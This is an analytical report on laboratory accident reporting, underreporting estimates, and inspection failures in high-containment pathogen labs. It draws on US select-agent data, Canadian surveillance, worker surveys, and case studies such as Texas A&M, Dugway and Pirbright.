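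A single total thus combines a hospital technician's accidental exposure to a sample with a leak in a high-containment laboratory. In *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk*, an article from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre, one biosafety specialist favoured separating workers' exposures from thefts and losses. The specialist argued that some exposures are bound to happen and that treating them as an occupational health issue would encourage staff to report them.

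### Canada's national count

Canada collects reports on a much wider range of microbes. Its surveillance system, Laboratory Incident Notification Canada, began in December 2015. It covers every licensed facility that works with pathogens of Risk Group 2 or above, on a scale where 4 is the most dangerous. Risk Group 2 includes common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, which are not select agents in the United States.

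*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analyses 185 reports from 2024. Laboratories classed 102 as exposures, and follow-up ruled out 31. The remaining 71 affected 132 people and included one confirmed and two suspected infections. Another 67 reports, which the system counts separately, concerned events in which the laboratory suspected no exposure.

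The 71 confirmed exposures in 2024 amount to 67.5 per 1,000 active licences. The rate was 61.5 in 2023 and averaged 55.5 from 2016 to 2023, with a low of 38.2 in 2022 and a high of 95.4 in 2018. The 2024 rate was not statistically significantly different from the average. Chance alone could easily move a yearly total of 71 up or down by 15. Tran and colleagues suggest that the rate rose recently because laboratories returned to normal work after the pandemic and became more familiar with the reporting system, which the government had been teaching them about.

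A rate per licence is more informative than a bare count, but a licence can cover a small room or a large hospital. In 2024, government public health laboratories had 262 exposures per 1,000 licences, hospitals had 157 and private companies had 11.5. Companies held half of all licences and reported only six exposures. They may do less hands-on work per licence, work more safely or report less, and the system does not collect the workforce figures that would help to distinguish these explanations. The public health laboratories' high rate is not confined to 2024. They submitted 56 of the 573 mandatory exposure reports between January 2016 and September 2025, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Exposure Incident Trends in the Public Health Sector*. That is about 10% of reports, while they held 4% of licences in 2024.

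American registered entities reported 83 releases in 2024, or about 361 per 1,000 entities, more than five times the Canadian rate. This does not mean that American laboratories are more dangerous, because a registered entity often has several laboratories and the American figure includes releases that exposed nobody. Canada also does not require reports of some events that the United States counts. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* treats reports of exposures to unprocessed patient samples, and of accidents at facilities that need no licence, as voluntary.

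Canadian laboratories must investigate each exposure and name its root causes, so their reports give more detail than the American categories. They named an average of 2.35 causes per exposure in 2024. Human factors, meaning lapses or shortcuts, appeared in 62% of cases. Problems with written procedures appeared in 38%, with equipment in 34%, with training in 32%, with management and oversight in 28% and with communication in 25%. Tran and colleagues also read the written descriptions and found that many exposures happened when staff handled cultures on an open bench without knowing they contained a more dangerous microbe, the same pattern as in American clinical laboratories. This may help explain why Risk Group 3 pathogens made up 36% of the identified agents, although only 7% of licences were for that group.

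The median delay between an accident and its report fell from 16 days in 2016 to 5 in 2024. The longest delay in 2024 was 57 days, compared with 2,062 days for one accident in 2018. Part of the apparent improvement comes from the cut-off date, because Tran and colleagues extracted their data on January 10, 2025, and could not include 2024 accidents that laboratories reported later. Totals for past years do change. The number of exposures for 2016 to 2022 rose from 361 in the Public Health Agency of Canada's *New publication on exposure and non-exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022* to 371 in the newer yearly figures.

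### Causes and frequencies

Neither country publishes how much work its laboratories do, so the figures don't show accident rates per hour of work or per experiment. They also don't show what share of accidents laboratories report. Tran and colleagues state that underreporting is possible and that they cannot estimate its scale.

Laboratories also discover some infections without knowing of any accident. In 2015, annual blood tests at two American entities found antibodies to select agents in three workers, and nobody could identify an event to explain them. Two of the three also worked with sheep, a possible source outside the laboratory. The regulations do not require annual blood tests, and only some entities do them. An entity that tests its staff can therefore have more to report than an equally safe one that does not.

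Reports are better evidence about the kinds of error that occur. They show that open-bench work with unidentified samples is a recurring problem in both countries, and a laboratory can act on that without knowing the exact rate. But the proportions can mislead, because staff notice some accidents more easily than others. Suppose laboratories have 100 needlesticks and report 90% of them, and have 300 unnoticed or doubtful airborne exposures and report 10%. The record would then contain 90 needlesticks and 30 airborne exposures, so needlesticks would look three times as common as airborne exposures when they were actually a third as common.

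## How many accidents go unreported

In 2013–2015, 201 of 275 entities (73%) reported nothing, which worried CDC officials. But a laboratory may report nothing because it is careful or because it is secretive, and telling which requires other evidence.

### Entities that report nothing

An entity may send few reports because it does little work. The entity that sent 56 reports was one of only six that worked at level 4, and it had more lead researchers and select agents than any other. The remaining 274 entities sent 285 reports. If they averaged four laboratories each, as continuously registered entities did, they sent about 0.26 reports per laboratory over the three years. At that rate, the chance of reporting nothing in three years would be 77% for an entity with one laboratory, 46% for one with three, and 10% for one with nine. A few large entities pull the average up, so many must have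 had fewer than four laboratories, and size probably explains much of the non-reporting.

The CDC asked HHS OIG to look further, and the OIG surveyed 21 entities of various sizes and types in March and April 2017. Fourteen had reported at least one event since they registered. The other seven had never reported one and told the OIG that they had never had an event to report.

| | Had reported (14 entities) | Had never reported (7 entities) |
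|---|---|---|
| Average number of laboratories | 9 | 3 |
| Worked at level 3 or 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Named fear of punishment as an obstacle | 2 | 3 |
| Named fear of a damaged reputation | 4 | 0 |
| Suggested better training or guidance on reporting | 4 | 5 |

Ten of the 21 named actual or potential obstacles to reporting. Eight of them mentioned fear of negative consequences, and three mentioned a burdensome process. One entity wanted the program to "decriminalize" reporting because it felt that people who report were presumed guilty. Another objected that releases are reported on the same form as thefts and losses, which makes an ordinary laboratory exposure look like a crime.

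Fear of punishment was more common among the silent entities, but with so few entities, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The gap in requests for training is slightly stronger evidence, since one at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. It suggests that some silent entities were unsure what they had to report. HHS OIG cautioned against reading much into differences between such small groups.

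HHS OIG found no evidence of underreporting at any of the 21 entities. It relied on the entities' own statements, which it did not verify, and on the absence of any inspection citations for failure to report in 2013–2015 at the seven entities that had reported no releases. Neither is strong evidence. HHS OIG can fine an entity up to $500,000 for each violation of the select agent rules, so an entity that told it about an unreported release would have risked a fine.

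The absence of citations means little because inspectors almost never cite anyone for failing to report. Only 28 of the 8,111 observations in HHS OIG's earlier review, about one for every 18 inspections, concerned the duty to notify the program of a theft, loss or release. If inspectors had distributed those 28 citations at random among the 275 entities, any given group of seven would have had a 49% chance of receiving none. To cite a failure to report, an inspector has to find traces of an accident and then notice that no report exists. Entities seldom look for such failures either, as their self-inspection records showed.

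The seven entities' long period without reports is also somewhat harder to explain by their size. At the rate calculated above, an entity with three laboratories would have had about a 10% chance of reporting nothing from 2008, when the program first issued guidance on reporting, to the survey nine years later. Their work may have been safer than average, since one only stored agents and three worked no higher than level 2. The survey results are consistent with either full reporting or substantial underreporting.

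### Surveys of laboratory workers

A better method is to ask workers about accidents and then ask or check whether anyone reported them. Two small studies outside the United States did this, though neither was specifically in high-containment laboratories.

*Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* gives preliminary results from a survey of 116 staff at 108 health facilities in 2014–2015. Eighty-nine of the staff had experienced at least one incident, most often a spill or an injury from a needle or other sharp object. Of those 89, 33 (37%) had not reported their incidents. The odds of reporting were about three times as high for sharps injuries as for other incidents.

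In the Kenyan study, only 25 of the 116 worked at a facility with a mechanism for reporting exposures, so at least 31 of the 56 who reported must have done so informally, perhaps by telling a supervisor. The share of incidents missing from any official record was therefore probably well above 37%.

*Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared workers' questionnaire answers with official records at an institute of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, a public health research body in Brazil. Workers described 29 accidents, but the institute's files held only 16 official reports, which leaves 13 (45%) unreported. The files contain two cuts involving biological material and the questionnaires only one, so at most 15 of the official reports can match an accident the workers described. On that reading, at least 14 of the 29 accidents (48%) went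 unreported.

Minor injuries were the most likely to go unreported. None of the five scratches was officially reported, compared with two of the four bites and both splashes onto the eyes or mouth. Like the Kenyan result for sharps, this suggests that many workers don't report injuries that seem trivial, although a scratch from an infected animal can transmit disease. Because there were only 29 accidents, the statistical margin around the 45% figure runs from about 28% to 62%. The total also includes falls, burns and blows from a horse's head, which have little to do with containment.

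*Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium* (Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, 2015) is the largest survey and covered accidents and infections between 2007 and 2012. One anonymous questionnaire went to 206 institutions that work with pathogens or genetically modified organisms, and 192 safety officers and occupational health staff at 119 of them (58%) completed it. A separate questionnaire went to 873 employees at 26 institutions that handle microbes known for infecting laboratory staff, and 417 (48%) answered.

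About half of the employees recalled an accident in the previous five years, but at about 90% of their institutions, at least one respondent recalled one. Willemarck and colleagues inferred that many people do not know about accidents in their own workplace. Even an anonymous survey can therefore undercount accidents. Its results can also be skewed in either direction if people who have seen accidents are more or less willing than others to answer.

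The review *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* gives the Belgian survey's national estimate as roughly 1,000 possible events a year. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from the respondents who gave exact numbers, while others wrote only "daily" or "monthly". It also counts every kind of spill and breakage, and only a quarter of the respondents worked in level 3 laboratories. Belgium had no systematic reporting of such accidents, so there is no official total to compare it with.

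### Infections that few people hear about

Infections are rarer than accidents but harder to overlook. After removing likely duplicates and mistakes, Willemarck and colleagues counted between 75 and 94 laboratory-acquired infections over the survey period. Journals had published only three Belgian cases since 2000. Even if all three occurred during the survey period, journals reported at most about 4% of the infections.

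The safety staff also seem to have known of only a minority of the infections. They named 26 across 119 institutions, while employees at 26 institutions named 68. Up to 19 infections may have been named by both groups, which is why the lower total is 75, so the safety staff named at most 28% of those the employees named. Safety officers at some of those 26 institutions may not have answered, and others may have forgotten cases or been new to the job. Still, safety officers can't report an infection that nobody has mentioned, and in the American program it is the Responsible Official who must report to the government.

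Some of the Belgian infections may not have come from laboratories. The respondents themselves judged where the infections came from, and the list includes rubella and herpes viruses, which people commonly catch elsewhere. In Canada, reporting is compulsory. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, or 1.5 a year. The Belgian survey implies 15 to 19 infections a year in a country with less than a third of Canada's population. Belgian respondents may have blamed the laboratory too readily, Canadian laboratories may miss or fail to report many infections, or both. The Belgian definition also includes infections without symptoms, which a laboratory finds only if it tests for them.

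Worldwide reviews depend on published reports. In 2024, Blacksell and colleagues reviewed cases from 2000 to 2021 in *The Lancet Microbe*. According to a later review, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, they found 309 incidents, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, and about 69% of the incidents involved procedural errors by staff. The total averages about 14 incidents a year worldwide, slightly fewer than the Belgian survey implies for Belgium alone. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* found only 27 reports from that region between 1982 and 2016. Such reviews can show which pathogens and procedures cause accidents, but very little about how often accidents happen.

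An older estimate of the published share is much higher. In the 1970s the American microbiologist Robert Pike compiled 3,921 infections, some published and some not. The Asia-Pacific review puts the published share at 64%, or 2,465 cases. But Willemarck and colleagues give 2,465 as the number of Pike's cases in the United States, so one of the two accounts is probably mistaken. Pike could count only the unpublished infections that someone told him about, so the true published share must have been lower.

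### Reports that the program could not find

People can also lose track of an accident after a laboratory has reported it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested this in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016). GAO looked for incidents of incomplete inactivation, in which staff treat a pathogen to kill it, take it out of containment for research or vaccine work, and later learn that some of it was still alive.

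The Select Agent Program first told GAO of 10 such incidents that occurred between 2003 and 2015. GAO then searched the program's database of accident reports and found 11 more, which the program confirmed. The program had identified 10 of 21, or 48%. Program officials said a fuller reading of the reports could turn up others, which would lower that share. The NIH, which collects reports on genetically engineered pathogens, first said it knew of no such incidents, but GAO found four in the NIH's files, all among the 21.

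The laboratories had reported all 21 incidents, so these figures measure how well the program could recognise a pattern in its own files, not how much laboratories underreported. The reporting form had no field for incomplete inactivation, so officials could not search for it. Without knowing how often the problem occurred or why, they could hardly write guidance to prevent it. The program added "inactivation failure" to the form in November 2017, and GAO considers all the recommendations from its review to have been carried out.

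GAO could not estimate how many incidents went unreported. It found one by chance, a failed inactivation of the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. That bacterium is not a select agent, and no rule required a report to any federal agency, so only the laboratory knew. The count of 21 is also not a good measure of scale, because the live anthrax that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground shipped for more than a decade counts as a single incident.

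### Hidden, unnoticed and misjudged accidents

An accident reaches the record only if someone notices it, judges that it must be reported, and then reports it:

*share reported = share noticed × share of those judged reportable × share of those actually reported*

Every worker survey misses the accidents that workers never noticed, so even honest answers can overstate the share that gets reported. Suppose, hypothetically, that workers notice 60% of accidents, recognise 80% of those as reportable and report 80% of the ones they recognise. The official record then contains 38% of all accidents, but an honest survey of the workers would put the figure at 64%.

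Accidents go unnoticed because the release of a pathogen is often invisible. Willemarck and colleagues also reviewed 309 infections from recent literature worldwide and found that the route of exposure was unknown in 45% and poorly defined in another 6%. Among the rest, inhalation was the most common route. Nobody could trace the infections revealed by the American workers' annual blood tests either. In such cases neither an amnesty nor a fine would produce a report of the original accident. Laboratories have to look for signs of an accident, for instance by testing staff for antibodies or testing treated samples for surviving pathogens.

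Testing can also miss surviving microbes. According to GAO, laboratories test only 1% to 50% of a treated sample, because they can't use the tested part for research. If a sample contains *n* surviving microbes, evenly mixed, and the laboratory tests a fraction *f* of it, the chance that the tested part contains at least one survivor is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 10 survivors, that chance is about 10% for a 1% test, 40% for a 5% test and almost 100% for a 50% test. Some laboratories don't test at all. At one university, a heating block failed to reach the right temperature, and staff took live *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, which causes a serious lung disease, out of containment. They had not tested the samples because the same step had worked "thousands of times" before.

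Workers notice other accidents but misjudge them. The American rules cover potential releases, so laboratories should report dropped plates and animal bites that did not break the skin, according to HHS OIG. A worker who sees no harm may not think of either as a release. In 2016 neither the select agent rules nor the national biosafety manual defined inactivation, and some of GAO's experts said this made it hard to know when an incident had occurred. Clear definitions and worked examples can help. Reports rose after the program issued guidance in 2008 and 2010, which suggests that many laboratories had been misjudging what to report.

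Sometimes a laboratory correctly judges that it has no duty to report an accident, as in the tuberculosis case, and other laboratories lose the chance to learn from its mistake. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* gives a parallel from aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington's Dulles airport and killed 92 people. Weeks earlier a United flight had nearly crashed for the same reason, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The gap was in the reporting system, so better training would not have fixed it.

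Hidden accidents are those that someone recognises as reportable but keeps quiet about, as when Texas A&M University failed to tell the CDC about a worker's infection in 2006. More guidance does not get these accidents reported. Eleven of the 21 entities in HHS OIG's survey wanted the program or the entities themselves to make reporting non-punitive and to make sure that staff knew it. One suggested telling staff that their jobs are at risk only if they conceal an accident. That combination makes sense, because leniency gives staff little reason to report an accident if concealing it is just as safe. Inspectors can make concealment riskier by comparing accident reports with medical records, repair logs and private interviews with staff.

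None of the studies measures how much each cause contributes. In the Kenyan and Brazilian surveys, trivial-looking incidents went unreported more often than serious ones. This fits misjudgement better than concealment, since people afraid of punishment would have more reason to hide serious incidents. But it doesn't rule out fear, because a worker who fears punishment may still report a needlestick to get treatment.

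### The range of estimates

The estimates of what goes missing run from about a third to nearly everything, largely because they count different things.

| Evidence | Missing from | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff with incidents, Kenya | Any report, including informal ones | 37% |
| Accidents among animal workers, Brazil | Official accident records | 45–48% |
| Incomplete inactivation that US laboratories had reported | The program's initial list | 52% |
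| Infections named by employees, Belgium | Infections named by safety staff | At least 72% |
| Infections found by survey, Belgium | Published cases | About 96% or more |

Only the Kenyan and Brazilian figures directly describe workers who failed to report accidents. They suggest that roughly 35% to 50% of the accidents workers noticed and remembered went unreported. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Kenyan one is a share of people and the Brazilian one is a share of accidents. Including unnoticed accidents would raise the figure by an unknown amount.

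The range also may not apply to American select agent laboratories. Their legal duty to report, yearly training and Responsible Officials should make reporting more complete than in a Kenyan clinic where most staff had no reporting mechanism. But they also have more to fear from their regulator, which might discourage reporting. If the range did apply, the 83 releases that registered entities reported in 2024 would mean that workers had noticed about 130 to 165.

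The United States can't calculate the rate from its own records either. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety* notes that the country has no comprehensive system for tracking accidents and near misses in high-containment laboratories, and that the number of such laboratories is unknown. The program could at least get a usable estimate for registered entities by having an independent body survey their staff anonymously and compare the answers with the reports on file.

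## Accidents and violations that inspectors missed or caught

For a few failures, investigators have worked out how long the fault lasted, whether inspectors visited during that time, and who finally noticed it. These cases show whether coverage, timing or recognition was the part of the detection formula that failed.

### Texas A&M University, 2006

On February 9, 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University cleaned a chamber researchers had used to spray *Brucella* as a fine mist. The worker had a doctorate and long experience with tuberculosis bacteria, but no training in *Brucella* and no authorisation to work with it. Tuberculosis usually infects people through the lungs, so the worker wore a respirator and loose-fitting glasses. According to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), investigators concluded that the *Brucella* entered through the worker's eyes.

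Nobody realised that the worker had been exposed. CDC inspectors made a routine visit on February 22, 13 days after the exposure, and left without learning of it. The worker fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and a doctor first diagnosed flu. The state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on April 16. The worker told the university, which was legally required to tell the CDC immediately but took another year to do so.

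Accounts differ on whether inspectors could have found the illness. Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny* describes an employee at home sick during the inspection, and one passage of GAO's 2007 testimony dates the visit to April. Another passage of the testimony and GAO's fuller 2009 report date it to February. If the visit was in February, the employee was not ill at the time.

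Inspectors had a better chance of finding the unapproved experiment. But the university had not told the program that it was spraying *Brucella*, so inspectors had no reason to check the training or the risk assessment for that work. Inspectors can therefore check almost nothing about an undeclared activity, even in a building they walk through.

The university left the infection unreported for about 12 months after the diagnosis was confirmed. An inspector who visited once every 36 months, at a random time, would have had a one-in-three chance of arriving during that period. Even then, the inspector might well have missed the violation. When GAO staff visited in November 2006, they asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the infection were in the room, and none mentioned it. During a second visit, in August 2007, the biosafety officer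 gave GAO an investigation report dated June 17, 2006, that discussed events from 2007. The university did not explain the discrepancy.

The Sunshine Project, a small nonprofit in Austin that monitored biodefence research, uncovered the infection. It had been requesting records under Texas's freedom of information law since October 2006, according to its statement in Fierce Biotech's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*. GAO's 2009 report describes this as a chance discovery, made while the group was reviewing documents on another subject. The group then demanded records of the infection, and the university reported the infection in April 2007.

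The CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work that month. While investigating, its inspectors found medical records showing that several other workers had raised antibody levels for *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university had not reported these either. Its officials said they had thought they needed to report only confirmed illnesses, and argued that some of the workers had been exposed to the bacterium elsewhere. The CDC disagreed. On June 30 it suspended all the university's select agent work, an order broader than any it had issued before, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

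In late July the CDC sent 18 investigators. They found at least seven cases of unapproved people having access to select agents, three missing vials, and an aerosol chamber that opened directly into the laboratory, as CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) reported. They also found poor documentation of the repairs that earlier inspections had required. Some of these faults had probably existed during routine visits. Inspectors had found many other problems at the university over three years, but a large team that knew what to look for found much more.

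Texas A&M paid a $1 million fine in February 2008, then the largest in the program's history. The university's new president had proposed the amount so that research could resume sooner, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008).

### Dugway Proving Ground, 2004–2015

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah supplied dead anthrax spores to laboratories that developed detectors and diagnostic tests. Staff killed the spores with gamma radiation, tested a sample of each batch for growth, and issued a "death certificate" if nothing grew. Dugway made 86 batches this way between 2004 and 2015. Some spores repeatedly survived the radiation, and this was the largest of the inactivation failures that GAO later counted nationwide.

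A private company discovered the problem in May 2015, when it grew live anthrax from a sample that should have been dead. Dugway then used a new CDC method to retest the 33 batches it still had, and found live spores in 17. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) traced samples from those 17 batches to 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counted 575 shipments. Nobody fell ill, and 31 people took preventive treatment.

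Dugway's staff had seen signs of trouble for years. Its records showed that radiation had failed to kill the spores about 20% of the time, according to Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016). Staff routinely irradiated the failed batches again. Daniel Sosin of the CDC told Congress that they should have recognised these failures as a sign that the method's safety margin was too small (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program*, 2016).

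On a rough estimate from these figures, Dugway's test caught about a third of the live batches. If 20 of every 100 batches showed growth, and 17 in 33 of the 80 that passed were also live, the test would have missed about 41 live batches and caught 20 of 61. A low rate is plausible because Dugway cultured only 5% of each sample, the smallest share at any of the military laboratories, according to The Washington Times (2015). A 5% test would catch a third of the live batches if each sample contained about eight surviving spores. The estimate ignores the second round of radiation, and the 33 stored batches may not be typical of all 86. Army investigators also could not rule out that some damaged spores had repaired themselves in storage, in which case the original test worked better than this estimate suggests.

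Inspectors visited Dugway every two to three years, so the fault lasted through at least four visits. If an inspector had a 70% chance of recognising it at each visit, the chance of missing it four times in a row would be under 1%. Four misses in a row would be as likely as not if the chance of recognising it were about 16% per visit. The timing of visits cannot explain the failure, so inspectors must have been very unlikely to recognise the fault.

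According to the Army's investigators, inspectors missed this because they read written procedures and checked the condition and cleanliness of the rooms, but did not review the protocols for producing dead spores. Laboratories also prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to cut back their select agent work during them. Sosin said the program required a laboratory to have a validated procedure and to test for surviving microbes, but did not review each procedure at each entity. An inspector could therefore confirm that Dugway had a method and a test without finding out whether either worked. More visits of the same kind would have added little, because each inspector would have looked at the same documents.

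The rules on dead material made the problem worse. Once Dugway certified a batch of spores as dead, the batch no longer counted as a select agent, and the laboratories that received it did not need to register. Inspections therefore did not cover those spores, even when the certificate was wrong.

The recipients were not much of a check either, since most had little reason to culture spores that came with a death certificate. The company that found the live anthrax had apparently received its sample without one, and so had not been told the spores were dead. Christian Hassell of the Department of Defense testified that the department had sent the sample as a blind test, to see whether companies could detect what was in it.

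Regulators already had reasons to distrust Dugway. In 2007 another recipient, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found live anthrax in a shipment that Dugway had treated with a different method, chlorine dioxide. A Dugway worker had seen bacteria growing in one test tube, thrown that tube away and certified the rest of the batch. In 2010 Dugway sent out botulinum neurotoxin wrongly labelled as a small enough amount to be exempt. Dugway failed an Army inspection in 2011 because of such shipments. By 2015, federal regulators had identified at least four violations there and sent at least two formal notices, according to Federal News Network (2015). They imposed no fines because Dugway belongs to the government.

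Dugway is also a case of weak follow-up. Inspectors and regulators recognised some serious faults, but commanders played them down and did not ask whether other work had similar problems. A wider review by the Pentagon's inspector general found that other military laboratories also failed to correct faults that inspectors had recorded (National Geographic, 2016).

A later, closer investigation of Dugway found staff misconduct that the first had not. A 30-day Pentagon review concluded in July 2015 that staff appeared to have followed their protocols and that the protocols were deficient, according to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). The later Army team interviewed 69 witnesses, read records back to 2004 and watched 90 days of security video. It found that some staff had manipulated the data behind death certificates for anthrax samples. The video also showed a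 technician, days after the scandal broke, dropping a culture dish, picking it up and carrying on without reporting it.

In August 2015 the Army team also tested surfaces at Dugway and found contamination outside the primary containment. It told the CDC, which inspected again and suspended Dugway's registration for all select agents on August 31, three months after the company's discovery. The Army investigators identified 12 people who might face discipline, but concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible for the shipments, partly because scientists knew too little about how much radiation kills anthrax spores. All four military laboratories that made dead anthrax had gone beyond the published data, though the 63 batches tested from the other three contained no live spores.

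### Hidden faults at Pirbright and the CDC

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among livestock, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The Institute for Animal Health, a government-backed research institute, and Merial, a vaccine company, both worked with the live virus at Pirbright under government licences. Investigators found cracked and leaking drains, displaced joints and tree roots inside the pipes. They suspected that contaminated waste water had leaked into the soil and that vehicles had carried the virus away in mud, but they never established the cause for certain.

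Damage like this develops slowly, so timing again does not explain why nobody dealt with it earlier. Pirbright did not regularly test its drains, and its occupants disagreed about who was responsible for maintaining a key pipe. An inspector who only visits the laboratories cannot see that the drain beneath them is broken. Someone has to run a camera through the pipe or pressure-test it, and each occupant could believe that this was the other's job.

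Nobody discovered the leak at Pirbright until animals fell sick. The government gave its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, responsibility for inspecting laboratories like those at Pirbright, and gave inspectors power to order improvements or stop work. The site's operators tested and relined all the drains. Local authorities judged the evidence insufficient to prosecute anyone.

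The CDC had a similar hidden fault at its Atlanta campus. In June 2007, lightning cut both the main and the backup power to a new level 4 building for about an hour, stopping the fans that keep air flowing inward. Construction workers had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, part of the building's electrical protection, and the CDC's facility managers had not noticed. The building contained no pathogens yet, but an outside investigation then found similar damage at the building that housed the CDC's older level 4 laboratories.

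The new building was not registered, so the Select Agent Program took no action. Building codes did not require anyone to monitor the grounding. The CDC has since tested it every year. When construction damaged the grounding again in January 2008, people saw it happen, but no one repaired it until the following week.

### Reedley, California, 2022–2023

The laboratory in Reedley, a small city in California's Central Valley, was outside the inspection system. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose running out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside, people were working in an unlicensed laboratory run by a company that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. When officials searched the building in 2023, they found hundreds of mice and many containers labelled with the names of pathogens, including HIV and the malaria parasite.

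Federal inspections did not cover the laboratory, so the inspectors' skill and the frequency of their visits made no difference. CDC staff who came in 2023 relied on the sample labels without testing the contents, and reported no sign of select agents. If the labels were right, the Select Agent Program would have had no reason to inspect the laboratory even if it had known the address.

No American law covers all high-containment laboratories, as GAO noted in 2009. Britain requires new laboratories of this kind to get a licence or consent before they start work with animal or genetically modified pathogens. A similar rule in the United States would cover laboratories that obey the law, but an operator who hides from the city would probably not register with the federal government either. Finding hidden laboratories depends on people who visit buildings for other reasons, such as code officers,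 landlords and firefighters.

### Fort Detrick, 2001–2025

The Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had an anthrax leak before the current inspection program existed. In December 2001, a co-worker told the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins about unsafe handling and a possible exposure. Ivins, whom the FBI later accused of sending that year's anthrax letters, took samples from shared offices and cleaned the co-worker's desk and computer, but did not tell his superiors. He took more samples after a spill the following April. This time the results became known, and the Army tested the whole building. It found anthrax in four rooms of one laboratory suite and in unprotected areas outside it.

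The FBI's accusation in August 2008 led the Select Agent Program to inspect the institute for two weeks that September. Inspectors found a serious problem with the inventory, but only after a criminal investigation had prompted them to look. The program believed that its findings contributed to the Department of Defense's decision to stop work at the institute and recount everything.

The 2019 case is a clearer success for routine oversight. A flood in May 2018 had disabled the steam plant that sterilised the institute's waste water, and the replacement chemical system proved unreliable. CDC inspectors visited in June 2019 and found problems with the system and with staff training and procedures. In July the CDC ordered the institute to stop its select agent work. The institute resumed limited work that November and regained full permission in spring 2020. Inspectors visit level 4 laboratories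 every year, so they were very likely to arrive before a fault that lasted this long was fixed, and they had physical equipment to examine when they did.

The NIH's Integrated Research Facility, which also has level 4 laboratories, stopped work in April 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, said that problems involving contract staff had damaged the facility's safety culture. Press reports described an allegation that one worker had made a hole in another's protective equipment. The NIH put the facility's director on leave. According to the public explanation, the decision to stop work came from managers above the facility, not from a routine inspection.

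An inspector would have been very unlikely to catch an act like the one in the press reports. If the damaged equipment stayed in use for one day, and inspectors visited once a year and recognised the damage 70% of the time, they would have about a 0.2% chance of catching it. Co-workers are there every day, so the facility depends on them to notice such an act and on managers to respond when they report it.

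### Who discovers faults

The table compares the main cases. The last column gives the part of the formula that did most to decide the outcome.

| Case | How long the fault lasted | Oversight meanwhile | Who raised the alarm | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M infection | 14 months from exposure to report | Routine visit 13 days after exposure | Outside group, using public records | Timing and recognition |
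| Dugway anthrax | About 12 years | Visits every two or three years | Company that received a sample | Recognition |
| Pirbright drains | Probably years | Government licences | Nobody until farm animals fell ill | Recognition |
| CDC grounding cable | Unknown | Building not yet registered | Nobody until the power failed | Coverage |
| Reedley laboratory | Probably months | None | City code officer | Coverage |
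| Fort Detrick, Army, 2019 | Up to about a year | Yearly visits | CDC inspectors | Timing and recognition, both good |
| Fort Detrick, NIH, 2025 | Unclear | Yearly visits | Managers above the facility | Timing |

Routine inspectors raised the alarm in only one of the seven cases. Routine inspections did not uncover two other long-running faults either. GAO told Congress in 2017 that the Department of Homeland Security had discovered in 2016 that a private laboratory had been sending one of the department's training centres a toxic form of ricin since 2011. In 2014 the NIH discovered decades-old smallpox vials in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory's storage room on the NIH campus. The ricin, like the Dugway anthrax, was a faulty product sent to a recipient who had a chance to test it. Most unsafe practices stay inside the laboratory, where customers cannot find them.

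Staff often knew something was wrong before any outsider did. The infected worker at Texas A&M told the university, and Dugway's technicians saw growth in batches that should have been dead. At Fort Detrick, a co-worker raised a warning and a researcher took samples months before the Army did its own testing. In each case the information went no further than a colleague or manager. An inspector could learn of such problems by interviewing staff privately and checking medical and test records.

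Famous cases over-represent inspection failures, because a fault that inspectors find and a laboratory quietly repairs rarely makes the news. The cases therefore do not show that inspectors miss six out of seven serious faults. Suppose laboratories have 100 serious faults and inspectors catch 80 of them. If two of those 80 lead to publicised shutdowns, and five of the 20 missed faults cause publicised accidents, then five of the seven famous cases will be inspection failures, even though inspectors caught 80% of the faults. These numbers are invented, but the real ones could be distorted just as badly.

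The selection can also make inspectors look more effective than they are, because nobody can write a case study of a fault that was never found. GAO's 2007 testimony on Texas A&M reported that experts did not know whether the university's failures were "the tip of the iceberg or the iceberg". The Sunshine Project found the infection by chance, and one of nearly 200 recipients discovered Dugway's live spores by culturing its sample. Otherwise, either fault could have lasted much longer.

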